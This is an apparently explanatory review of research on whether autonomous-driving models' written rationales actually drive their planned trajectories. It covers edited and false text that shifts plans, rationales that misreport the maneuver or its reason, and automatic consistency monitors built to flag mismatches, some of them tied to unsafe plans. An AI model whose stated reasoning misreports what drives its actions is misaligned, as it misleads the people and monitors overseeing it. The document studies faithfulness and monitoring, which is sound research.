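### Few runs, in a simulator unlike Alpamayo's training data

CARLA's images look different from the real-road recordings that the Alpamayo models learned from. Uber's researchers could not test the models on those recordings because of licensing restrictions. They expect that the unfamiliar images weakened the models' vision and gave the text more influence, so they regard the effect sizes as probable upper limits. The collisions in particular may overstate how easily a sentence could override the cameras on a real road. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings of the kind Alpamayo trained on and found that Alpamayo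 1.5 responded to changes in the text's meaning, but at most about a fifth as strongly as to blanked cameras.

The researchers are more confident that the direction of the effect would hold on real roads, because it "reflects the cross-attention architecture", which lets Alpamayo's trajectory decoder draw on the text. That design makes an effect possible but doesn't determine its direction or size. Alpamayo 1 has the same design and responded far less. A better reason to expect the same direction is that the model learned from real driving in which text about stopping was paired with trajectories that stopped.

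The number of runs was also small: seven for Alpamayo 1.5 on the urban road, four for each obstacle and three for ORION's closed-loop drives. Repeated runs on one road show that a result isn't due to the model's random sampling, but they are much weaker evidence about other roads. The tests of single plans covered only two roads, both empty.

On those roads, every warning described something that wasn't there. The test therefore shows whether false text can change the trajectory, but not how much the model's ordinary, mostly true text contributes when the images already contain the same information. The researchers also didn't remove an object that a rationale named to see whether the car had been reacting to it.

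## The KAIST experiments: editing the rationale and erasing the object it names

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published experiments on recordings of real roads in which they edited rationales and erased objects that the rationales named. They tested ORION, Alpamayo 1 (under its earlier name, Alpamayo-R1), Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, a model from the University of California, Los Angeles.

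ORION and AutoVLA planned trajectories for 799 of DriveLM's real street scenes. The two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA planned them for 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset. All four models write their text before planning and can use it to plan, and the experiments tested whether they do.

### How AutoVLA joins text and action

In *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes the text and then continues the same sequence with the trajectory, without a separate trajectory decoder. The model receives four recent frames from each of three cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction such as "Turn Left". Its text describes the scene, picks out the important objects, predicts what other road users will do, and ends with a driving decision.

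Ten action tokens follow, each covering half a second. Each token stands for one of 2,048 short movements, defined by a change in position and heading (Δx, Δy, Δθ). A program joins the movements end to end to form a five-second path. At a steady 8 metres per second on a straight road, each token would move the car about 4 metres, and the full path would be 40 metres long.

The model chooses each action token *a*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on everything earlier in the sequence:

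p(*a*ₜ | *x*, text, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The text can therefore influence the trajectory as directly as the images and the instruction in *x*, but the training did little to make the model use it. A larger vision-language model wrote much of the reasoning in the training data after receiving the driver's true action as a hint, which is the hindsight problem again. In reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues rewarded good driving and penalised long text, but did not reward agreement between the text and the driving.

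AutoVLA also has a "fast" mode that skips the reasoning. In this mode, it outputs a short fixed statement that no reasoning is needed, then the action tokens. On nuScenes, the average error was 0.41 metres for a version that produced only actions and 0.40 metres for one with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many nuScenes scenes are too simple for reasoning to help.

### Five ways to edit a rationale

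Manalu and colleagues kept the images and all other inputs fixed, replaced the model's text, and had it plan again. They used five edits:

| Edit | What it does | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the text | "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" | Nothing |
| Filler | Substitutes meaningless tokens of the same length | "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" | A string of full stops and line breaks |
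| Swap | Inserts the decision sentence from another scene | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" | "Accelerate to maintain following distance to the lead vehicle" |
| Mistake | Has a language model rewrite the decision | "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" | "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side" |
| Negate | Contradicts the decision using a fixed template | "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" | "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to stop" |

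The last three edits all give the driving model a new decision. A Qwen language model labelled the original decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and direction (left, straight or right), and the new decision had to differ in at least one of these. A Llama model wrote the rewrites for the mistake edit, and the other two edits used existing wording. A driving model that acts on the stated decision should respond to all three edits.

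A model may also react to unfamiliar wording. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues had Llama write a paraphrase of each rationale with the same meaning. They then calculated a paired effect for each scene *s* and edit *T*:

*d*_T(*s*) = D(*a*_T(*s*), *a*_self(*s*))

Δ_T(*s*) = *d*_T(*s*) − *d*_paraphrase(*s*)

Here *a*_self is the trajectory the model plans from its own text, *a*_T is the one it plans from the edited text, and D is the displacement between them, either ADE or FDE. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the paired effect is 0.6 metres.

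The subtraction uses distances without directions, so it can hide a real difference. If the paraphrase moves the plan 0.3 metres forward and the edit moves it 0.3 metres back, the paired effect is zero. A positive effect doesn't show which way the plan moved either.

### The scale set by blanking the cameras

The models plan over different lengths of time, so their displacements in metres are not directly comparable. Manalu and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the displacement from blanking the same model's cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, the mistake edit moved the trajectory by 0.639 metres and blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the edit's effect was 19.5% as large.

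These are the average effects on ADE in metres, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase, with the percentage of the camera effect in brackets:

| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 (19.0%) | 0.393 (16.6%) | 0.012 (0.5%) | 0.196 (8.3%) | 0.016 (0.7%) | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 (7.4%) | 0.194 (8.0%) | 0.022 (0.9%) | −0.018 (−0.7%) | 0.107 (4.4%) | 2.41 |
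| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 (25.9%) | 0.440 (17.1%) | 0.112 (4.3%) | 0.261 (10.1%) | 0.037 (1.4%) | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 (6.8%) | 0.027 (0.8%) | 0.070 (2.2%) | 0.483 (14.9%) | 0.101 (3.1%) | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 (0.2%) | 0.098 (3.0%) | 0.475 (14.5%) | 0.639 (19.5%) | 0.600 (18.3%) | 3.28 |

The percentages don't measure how much of the trajectory is due to the text and how much to the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes the lanes, the lights and every other road user at once, and any single sentence is unlikely to matter as much. Manalu and colleagues don't specify whether the models wrote new text after the cameras were blanked. If the models did, the camera figure includes any effect the new text had on the trajectory.

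It would be better to compare the shift with the displacement that fully carrying out the new decision would produce. In the crosswalk example, switching from keeping speed to slowing down changes the plan by an ADE of 7.5 metres, so a shift of 0.639 metres would be a small response. But changing a half-metre nudge left to a half-metre nudge right moves the plan by at most one metre, so 0.639 metres would be most of the full displacement. An average over both kinds of edit can't distinguish a model that half follows every edit from one that follows only the edits that require small changes.

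### Alpamayo 1.5 responds to wrong text but hardly misses its own

All three changes of decision affected Alpamayo 1.5's output, by 14.5% to 19.5% of the camera effect, and filler had much less effect. This is expected of a model that uses the meaning of its text, and it supports Uber's result on images of the kind the model was trained on.

Deleting the text, however, barely changed the planned path, moving it only 0.005 metres more than a paraphrase did. This is probably because the model's own text usually repeats what the decoder already gets from the images and the car's recent motion, and matters mainly when it contradicts them. In the crosswalk scene, "road clear, keep speed" would make this car brake less, but removing "slow for the pedestrian" would change almost nothing. The rationale can act as a mediator, but the car doesn't seem to need it to slow down.

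*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports findings consistent with these results. It estimated how much each part of Alpamayo 1.5's language model matters for writing the rationale and for planning the trajectory. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 layers and diverged in the last 14. In those later layers, the parts that mattered for the rationale worked mainly on text, while planning still used the images and the car's motion as well. Kim, Son and colleagues also tested several ways of removing 24% of the whole model's parameters. Compared with their method, the best alternatives preserved driving about as well but did far more damage to the model's ability to answer questions about driving. This is only indirect evidence about rationales, because answering questions is a different task from writing a rationale.

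Alpamayo 1 reacted strongly to only one of the three edits that changed the decision. The mistake edit's effect was 14.9% of the camera effect, compared with 2.2% for swap and 3.1% for negate. If only the stated decision mattered, the three edits should have had similar effects, so something else about the rewritten sentences probably contributed. Version 1.5's more even response may come from its reinforcement learning, the only difference Manalu and colleagues mention, or from its newer language model.

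### AutoVLA and ORION respond to missing text

For AutoVLA on DriveLM, blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 2.37 metres. Deleting the text moved it by 0.450 metres, or 19.0% as far, and inserting another scene's decision moved it by 0.012 metres, or 0.5% as far. Removing the text therefore changes the model's plan, but replacing "slow down" with "accelerate" can leave the path nearly the same.

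Manalu and colleagues conclude that for AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text matters more than its content. Deletion and filler averaged 15.65% of the camera effect across the two models and both sets of recordings, while the three changes of decision averaged 3.26%. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes doesn't explain it. The comparison is useful because the PhysicalAI-AV events are more varied than nuScenes, where Zhai and colleagues found that nearly 70% of the heading angles in the training data are within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of straight ahead.

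The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the edits changed different amounts of text. For the Alpamayo models, a new decision replaced the whole one-sentence rationale. For AutoVLA, it replaced only the block that gives the action and its reason, so the descriptions of the scene, the important objects and the other road users remained. AutoVLA could have used those descriptions to plan the original path. The deletion and filler edits apparently removed them too. For ORION, the edits changed the justification that comes after the recommended action, so the recommendation may have remained.

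AutoVLA was also never trained on examples with the reasoning left blank. They contained either full reasoning or a fixed statement that reasoning was unnecessary. Some of the 0.450 metres may therefore be due to the malformed input. Inserting the "fast" mode's fixed statement would have shown how the model plans without reasoning in a format it was trained on.

AutoVLA is not wholly insensitive to the meaning of its rationale. The mistake edit had 8.3% of the camera effect on DriveLM and 10.1% on PhysicalAI-AV, where it had more than half the effect of filler. ORION is a clearer case of insensitivity to meaning, because its trajectory moved slightly less after a reversed decision than after a harmless paraphrase. This is why its figure in the table is negative.

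### Erasing the object that the rationale names

In the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images and let the model write a new rationale as well as a new trajectory. They used PhysicalAI-AV because most of the DriveLM scenes lacked a single removable object that the model's text would identify. This left ORION out of the test.

The object depended on what each model had written, so the same scene could produce different cases for different models. The procedure had five steps:

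1. Extract the object from the rationale, such as "the stopped truck", and check that it is one physical thing that can be removed.
2. Have a detection model find it in the first frame where it is visible.
3. Have a segmentation model trace its outline, and a video model follow the outline through the remaining frames. Repeat this for every camera that shows the object.
4. Check the outlines by hand and correct them.
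5. Erase the object with an image-editing model that fills the gap with plausible background.

To choose the editing model, Manalu and colleagues had five people rate the results of three candidates on a sample of 100 outputs. The raters first judged how realistic an edited frame looked without seeing the original. They then compared it with the original and rated how well the object had been removed, whether its shadows and reflections were also gone, and whether the rest of the scene was intact. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 for RORem and 3.40 for DiffuEraser. Its advantage was largest on shadows, reflections and glare. Such traces can reveal an erased object, as when a red glow on the road shows that a car was braking there. A final check excluded cases where they remained.

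ObjectClear edits each image separately, unlike DiffuEraser, which is designed to keep video consistent across frames. The driving models receive several frames, so a flickering background could affect them even if each frame looks realistic on its own.

The final set had 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. In all of them, the new rationale stopped treating the erased object as present. The text therefore depends on what the cameras show, at least for objects of this kind. A grounded explanation requires this dependence, but a system that only captioned the images and had no connection to the steering would also show it.

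The trajectories did not always match the maneuver in the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's original text described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the edit, the text described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs. They give examples but no rate, so the mismatch could affect a handful of the 425 cases or most of them.

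Part of the mismatch may come from the car's recent motion, which they left unchanged in the model's input and which the human driver had produced while the object was there. If the driver had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, erasing the pedestrian leaves the braking in the data. The new rationale might then correctly describe a clear road while the trajectory continues to slow because of the earlier braking. This is a serious possibility because Cercola and colleagues found that past motion affects Alpamayo 1.5's forward movement far more than the cameras do.

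A rate would also need to be broken down by whether the object should have affected the driving. Chembu and colleagues call an object "active" if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading, and a "distractor" if it neither affects the car nor could soon start to. Erasing a distractor should not change the trajectory, so an unchanged path would mean that the original text gave a false reason, not that the planning was at fault. Active objects are hard to tell from distractors. When Chembu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 identify the active objects in 3,189 driving samples, human reviewers corrected 46% of its scene graphs, most often because it had treated a distractor as a cause.

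### Left in the text, right on the road

The third test involved no edits. Manalu and colleagues took the rationales that stated a move to the left or right and checked which side the model's own trajectory ended on.

| Model and recordings | Ended on the stated side | Rate | Median gap between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | Not given |
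| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

The 71 matches in 155 cases are well within the normal range for coin tosses, which would average 77 or 78. By this measure, the word "left" in an Alpamayo rationale gives no information about where the car will end up, though the measure is crude for a small nudge on a road that may itself be curving. ORION's rationales included a side too rarely to test.

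AutoVLA's score is high even though changing its stated decision barely moves its trajectory. The navigation instruction is the most likely common cause, since "Turn Left" can produce both the word and the turn. Agreement may be even easier if the instruction was derived from where the recorded car went next, which is the convention among researchers using nuScenes, as in *SWIFT* (2026), a paper on another driving model. Manalu and colleagues prepared AutoVLA's instructions for PhysicalAI-AV the way AutoVLA's developers had for nuScenes. Reversing the instruction while keeping the text fixed would show whether the trajectory follows the instruction or the text.

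Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its trajectories respond to edited text but don't match the direction stated in the text it writes itself, possibly because the text affects its speed more than its steering. A change of speed shifts a plan by many metres over several seconds, so it can account for most of the average displacement even if the text has no effect on steering. Uber's replacement sentences were also all about speed. Analysing edits to speed and edits to direction separately would test this explanation, but the published averages combine them.

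### The stated maneuver and the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between text and action varies from model to model and is often weaker than the text suggests. They argue that a rationale can be plausible and respond to changes in the scene without being a faithful explanation, and that developers should test whether it accounts for the action in addition to scoring text and driving separately. The edits support their conclusion for the stated maneuver but provide much less evidence about the stated reason, because no edit changed the reason while keeping the maneuver. In the example of the mistake edit, the edited text switches the side of both the truck and the nudge.

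A test of the reason alone would change "slow for the pedestrian" to "slow for the van". The result would be hard to interpret because a car may slow in the same way for both, in which case an unchanged trajectory would be correct. The test would work best where the reason determines the path. For example, the car might need to stop before the crosswalk for the pedestrian, but could drive further and stop behind the van.

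Each trial also produced only one plan for a recorded moment, and the car never continued driving with the edited text. Since such effects built up over time in Uber's simulations, a model whose plans seem to depend little on its text in the KAIST tests could still make serious errors if the same false sentence remained for several seconds.

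## Checking Alpamayo's rationales against the scene and the planned path

Anyone with a driving model's output can compare the rationale with the camera footage and the planned path. Unlike the edits in *VLADriveBench* and the KAIST experiments, this comparison doesn't change the model's text, and a car could in principle make it while driving. It tests whether a rationale is grounded and consistent, although some researchers have used it to draw conclusions about faithfulness.

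In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo 1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips, changing only the random seed, and reported an overall fidelity of 42.5%. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) manually judged 150 rationales that Alpamayo 1.5 generated in AlpaSim, a simulator that uses scenes reconstructed from real drives.

The 42.5% in Mayumu and colleagues' abstract is the average of two scores, 35.3% for agreement between text and scene and 49.6% for agreement between text and trajectory. But they present it there as a sign that the text matches the scene less than half the time.

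### Does the text match the scene?

For the first score, Mayumu and colleagues searched each rationale for words naming ten kinds of object and compared the results with automatic labels of the obstacles around the car. The score is a fraction:

entity fidelity = (objects both mentioned and present) / (objects mentioned, relevant or both)

An object counts as relevant if it is close enough to the car. Suppose the crosswalk scene contains the braking van, the pedestrian at the kerb and another car in the next lane. "Slowing for the van" and "Slowing for the pedestrian" each mention one of three relevant objects and score 33%, even if the car slowed only because of the van. A rationale that listed all three would score 100% whatever made the car slow down.

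The score therefore measures how completely the text describes the surroundings. That is a poor test for this model, because the training rationales described in *Alpamayo-R1* include only the factors that motivate the decision. A model that had learned to write such rationales perfectly would score low on a busy street. The labels also cover only vehicles and people, so they can't confirm a rationale about a red light.

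Other figures from the same study suggest that the rationales mostly match the scene. Mayumu and colleagues found 25 invented objects in the 282 runs for which they had obstacle labels (8.9%). When a rationale mentioned a vehicle ahead, the labels confirmed it 98.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% for crossing traffic.

Their most alarming result is that the text missed pedestrians in 94 runs. A run counted as a miss if there were pedestrians within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, and the text mentioned none of them. This included people walking along the pavement behind the car. Each clip was run three times, so the 94 cases may come from as few as 32 clips. The abstract describes them as a third of the scenes where pedestrians were relevant, but 94 is a third of all 282 runs. Some of these pedestrians may have mattered a great deal, but the count doesn't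 establish how many did, or whether the trajectory allowed for them.

Yu and colleagues' human judgements are more informative. Annotators saw the camera images and the rationale, but not the trajectory. They called a rationale reliable if its claims about the scene were true and visible, the maneuver was safe, and the reasons made sense of the maneuver. Of the 150 rationales, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane.

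Reliability depended heavily on the maneuver. Of the rationales for lane keeping, 61 of 75 were reliable, as were 40 of 52 for following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 for lane changes. To change lanes, the model has to work out where each lane leads and whether there is a gap, which it can't read directly from the image. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so the overall rate of two in three doesn't apply to ordinary driving, where lane keeping is much more common. One annotator labelled most of the set alone, and a second, who labelled ten of the same rationales, agreed on nine.

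A rationale can be true and still mention the wrong object. CausalDriveBench, which Chembu and colleagues published in September 2026, has 7,285 questions about which objects matter to the car. The objects are active, distractors or dormant. A dormant object might be a pedestrian beside the crosswalk who doesn't affect the car now but would after one step into the road. The best of ten driving models answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, while Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9%, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. On yes-or-no questions about whether an irrelevant object had influenced the car, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 16.7%.

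Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may partly explain why the scores were so far below chance. Several other driving models also scored about 15% on the questions about irrelevant objects, so these models may also tend to treat conspicuous objects as causes. Cosmos-Reason2, a general model from the family on which NVIDIA built Alpamayo, scored 70.6% overall, which suggests that training for driving reduced this ability. But answering a quiz is a different task from writing a rationale, and quiz scores had almost no correlation with trajectory accuracy across the 13 models tested.

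### Does the planned path match the text?

For their second score, Mayumu and colleagues looked for an action in the text and tested numerically whether the trajectory matched it. If the text said "stop", the speed at the end of the plan had to be below 0.5 metres per second, and 37.9% of stated stops failed this test. Of the stated decelerations, 31.0% failed. No statements about keeping the lane or nudging to one side failed.

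Some of the failed stops may have been proper stops that took longer than the 6.4 seconds Alpamayo plans ahead. A car that starts at 15 metres per second and brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared will still be moving at 2.2 metres per second when the plan ends, just over a metre from stopping. The test counts this as a contradiction. It would also fail a car that halts at a stop sign and then correctly drives on.

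Mayumu and colleagues' broader claim that 53.3% of the runs had low consistency is harder to interpret. That is about 160 runs, but they report only 78 mismatches, and each maneuver they list separately passed at least 62.1% of the time. At least half of the low scores therefore seem to have another cause. The most likely one is that the keyword search found no action it could test, so the rationale scored zero.

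They suggest that speed fails more often than steering because the decoder has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. This is doubtful, since Alpamayo's decoder produces the car's acceleration directly. The model they tested had also never been trained with NVIDIA's consistency reward.

Yu and colleagues found mismatches between rationales and trajectories in Alpamayo 1.5, even though it was trained with reinforcement learning. For each of the 100 reliable rationales, they judged whether the trajectory carried out the stated maneuver. Slowing down did not count if the text called for a full stop. In 26 cases, the trajectory did not follow the text. That left 74 of the original 150 outputs, about half, with a reliable rationale and a trajectory that followed it.

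### Why a bend looks like a lane change

People can't judge every plan while a car is driving, so Yu and colleagues built three automatic monitors and compared them with the human labels. The simplest is a reconstruction of the program behind NVIDIA's consistency reward, and it uses a list of 200 phrases to interpret the text. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 consistent plans. NVIDIA's own program may be better, but if it isn't, models have been trained against a rather poor measure of consistency.

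The second monitor gives the text and the planned positions to a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a mismatch. This method handles varied wording better, but the positions are hard to interpret without the road, because they are distances ahead and to the side relative to the direction the car initially faces. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car that stays in its lane for 40 metres ends up about 4 metres to the side (40² / (2 × 200)). That is more than the width of a typical lane, so following the road looks the same as changing lanes in those coordinates.

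In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the rationale was to nudge left around a trash bin. The monitor reported a contradiction because the planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But the lane curved right, and the car moved 1.5 metres left relative to the lane's centre, from 0.96 metres right of it to 0.54 metres left.

The third, lane-aware monitor corrects for this with a detailed map:

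1. Find the routes the car could take from its current position.
2. For each route, measure how far each planned position lies to the left or right of the lane's centre.
3. Choose the route with the smallest sum of squared distances.
4. Give the language model these distances along with the original positions.

Yu and colleagues tried both methods with four models as the judge:

| Judge | Mismatches caught, positions only (of 26) | Consistent plans wrongly flagged (of 74) | Mismatches caught, lane-aware (of 26) | Consistent plans wrongly flagged (of 74) |
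|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 21 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 21 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 23 | 22 |

The lane data improved every judge, mostly by removing wrong flags. Manalu and colleagues found a poor match between Alpamayo 1.5's stated and planned directions. Lane data might improve that match too, since their test would count a path like the one around the trash bin as a contradiction.

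Some errors remain because the monitor receives no information about other road users. It can't measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, so one judge rejected "keep distance" when the car sped up slightly. Judges can also be too literal. For example, Qwen3.5-4B rejected a stop because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second.

### Mismatches as a warning of danger

Annotators separately judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard. Of the 26 trajectories that did not follow their text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. If following the text were unrelated to safety, a split this uneven would occur in about one in a thousand samples. The main weakness is that the same few annotators assigned both labels.

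With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all 7 unsafe trajectories that departed from their rationales. It missed the other 2 unsafe trajectories because they matched their rationales. It also raised false alarms on 18 to 38 of the 91 safe plans, depending on the judge. Better judges could not eliminate these false alarms, because 19 of the safe plans did depart from their rationales. A perfect consistency monitor would therefore raise 26 alarms, 19 of them on safe plans.

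Even so, it did better than two simple safety monitors that ignore the text. One raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe plans and 33 safe ones. Yu and colleagues regard both monitors as basic reference points, and a stronger conventional monitor might do better.

They also collected 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, all with reliable rationales. The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of them, depending on the judge. Five of the 15 plans followed their rationales, so there was no mismatch for a consistency check to flag.

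The results also depend on people first removing the unreliable rationales. Another 8 unsafe trajectories came with the 50 rationales that failed the first check. One of these rationales was "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" when a car was coming the other way. If the trajectory had carried out that maneuver, the monitor would probably have approved it because it matched the text. A car on the road would need to detect such rationales automatically before it could rely on the comparison.

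The time a check takes is another obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a median of 3.75 seconds to check one with the lane-aware method. Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each possible score and writes no text, took 0.10 seconds, but it had the most false alarms. A driving model that chooses from a fixed set of decisions would be easier to check. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes one that states a speed decision, and gives a simple rule for identifying the same decisions in a planned path. A car could use this rule to detect a mismatch between the stated decision and the path without a language model.

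Frequent replanning also means a faulty plan may last only a fraction of a second. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B to test raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. They ran all these tests on recorded plans, so nobody yet knows whether braking or replanning in response to the alarms would make a car safer.

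### Blurred and noisy images

Another way to study the text without editing it is to degrade the images and see whether the text and the trajectory change together. Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each one. They called the outcome faithful if both outputs changed, and a "silent failure" if only the trajectory did:

| | Trajectory changed | Trajectory unchanged |
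|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 221 (83.4%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| Text unchanged | 38 (14.3%) | 1 (0.4%) |

These labels are stronger than the counts support. The trajectory changed in 97.8% of the cases where the text changed and in 97.4% of the cases where it did not. Unrelated outputs would give the same pattern. Only six trajectories counted as unchanged, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a connection.

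The 38 silent failures are also hard to interpret, because if blur makes the car plan to brake slightly earlier for the same pedestrian, the text should stay the same. The text also changes without blur. In 88 of the 100 clips, a new random seed produced a different rationale. The 83.4% would have to be compared with this ordinary variation to tell how much of the change was due to the blur.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran a much larger test at NVIDIA. They degraded each of 1,996 clips in eight ways: four levels of random noise, two of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright. They reset the random seed before each run to make the original and degraded versions comparable. Alpamayo 1's rationale changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. In those cases the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same.

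Priyadershi and Frtunikj calculated these distances by squaring the distance between each of the 64 pairs of points, adding the squares and taking the square root. If every point moves by *d* metres, the result is √(64*d*²) = 8*d*, so the two figures correspond to about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. Their threshold for an unsafe change, 5 metres, corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point, which is far less than the "multi-lane departure" they warn of. The average error against the human driver's path rose by at most 0.30 metres, from 2.00 to 2.30, under the heaviest noise.

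With a ratio of about five to one, a change in the text is still a useful warning sign. As an alarm, it caught 65% of the changes above the threshold and went off in 10% of the other cases. It worked best with slight noise, catching 79% with false alarms in 4%, and worst with heavy noise, where false alarms rose to 27%. A car can't use this alarm directly, because it has no clean version of a degraded image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing rationales from one moment to the next instead, but they have not tested this.

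None of this shows that the text changed the trajectory. If noise hides the van in the crosswalk scene, the language model may stop mentioning the van and the decoder may stop braking for it, even if the decoder never uses the words. Some clips are also more sensitive to noise than others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational.

The follow-up paper, *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), gives a further reason for doubt. If the meaning of the text drove the trajectory, a complete rewrite should usually move it further than a small edit, but the correlation between word overlap and the size of the shift was −0.027, practically zero. Among the changed rationales, 71% still described the same type of action, which fits poorly with the claim in *Lost in Fog* that mere rewording was negligible. A better test of meaning would compare the trajectory shifts for rationales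 that kept their type of action with the shifts for those that changed it.

The random seed may also have contributed. Rationales of different lengths use different numbers of random values, so the decoder may start from different noise and plan a different path even if the words have no effect on it. This is a guess about how the code works. Running the clean clips with several seeds would show how far random variation alone moves the trajectory.

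In their only direct change to the text, Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped generation after one token, leaving the model with almost no rationale. The average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, with the largest increase in lane changes. This is some evidence that the model drives better with its text, though the unusual input may explain part of the difference.

### Measuring the link with mutual information

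Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical criterion for a perfectly faithful model:

*I*(*R*; *T* | *X*) ≈ 0

Here *R* is the rationale, *T* is the trajectory and *X* is the model's input. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the trajectory once the input is known. It equals *H*(*T* | *X*) − *H*(*T* | *X*, *R*), where *H* is uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). They argue that a rationale grounded in the scene should add nothing to what the scene already determines.

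The criterion fails on simple cases. Suppose three models face a junction where either stopping or going would be reasonable:

| Model | *I*(*R*; *T* \| *X*) |
|---|---|
| Writes "stop" or "go" with equal chance, then does what it wrote | 1 bit |
| Writes "stop" or "go" with equal chance, but always stops | 0 bits |
| Always writes "stop" and always stops | 0 bits |

Given the input, the first model's trajectory is uncertain by one bit, and reading the text removes that uncertainty. The model fails the criterion even though its text states what it will do. The second model ignores its text and passes. The third always stops, so its text can't add information about the trajectory, and the model passes whether or not the text causes the stop.

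Studying language models, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They prove that this quantity must be above zero for the reasoning to help a monitor predict a property of the output better than the prompt alone allows. They also prove that a value above zero isn't enough, because the information the reasoning carries about the output may be unrelated to that property.

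For a model that generates its text first, a value above zero means that the text affects the trajectory, provided that *X* includes everything the model receives and the random choices for the two outputs are independent. Under those conditions, only the text can connect the two outputs once *X* is fixed. Researchers could estimate the value without editing anything, by running the same scene many times and checking whether runs with a "stop" rationale stop more often than runs with a "go" rationale. Mayumu and colleagues did not estimate it, and their three runs per clip are too few for this method. The method also works only in scenes where the model's text varies from run to run.

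A high value would still not show that the stated reason was true, since text can steer the car while misreporting what prompted it.

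## Why tests of the same model reach different verdicts

Studies of the Alpamayo models seem to contradict each other on two points. *VLADriveBench* calls Alpamayo 1.5's text "strongly causal", but Manalu and colleagues at KAIST conclude that text is "weakly coupled" to driving in the models they tested, which include Alpamayo 1.5. Mayumu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1's nudges and lane keeping always matched its text, but the KAIST team found that the model's paths ended on the stated side in 59 of 121 cases.

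The first conflict arises partly because Manalu and colleagues use "weakly coupled" to summarize four models together. In their detailed results, they describe one of those models, Alpamayo 1.5, as consistently sensitive to what its text says. The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from how each team measured the effect.

### Similar distances, different yardsticks

Uber's false warnings shortened the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in the first two seconds by 0.346 to 0.391 metres. KAIST's three changes of decision moved the end of the model's plan, at 6.4 seconds, by 1.65 to 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did. If Uber's text caused a constant extra deceleration, the lost distance would grow with the square of time, and at 6.4 seconds it would be (6.4 / 2)² = 10.24 times as large, or 3.5 to 4.0 metres. By this rough estimate, Uber's effect is about twice KAIST's.

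Unfamiliar images could account for some of that difference, since Uber tested the model in a simulator and KAIST used real recordings. KAIST's method could also have contributed, because it subtracted the effect of a paraphrase and many of its edits called for less than a full stop. Whatever its causes, a twofold difference doesn't explain why one team wrote "strongly" and the other "weakly".

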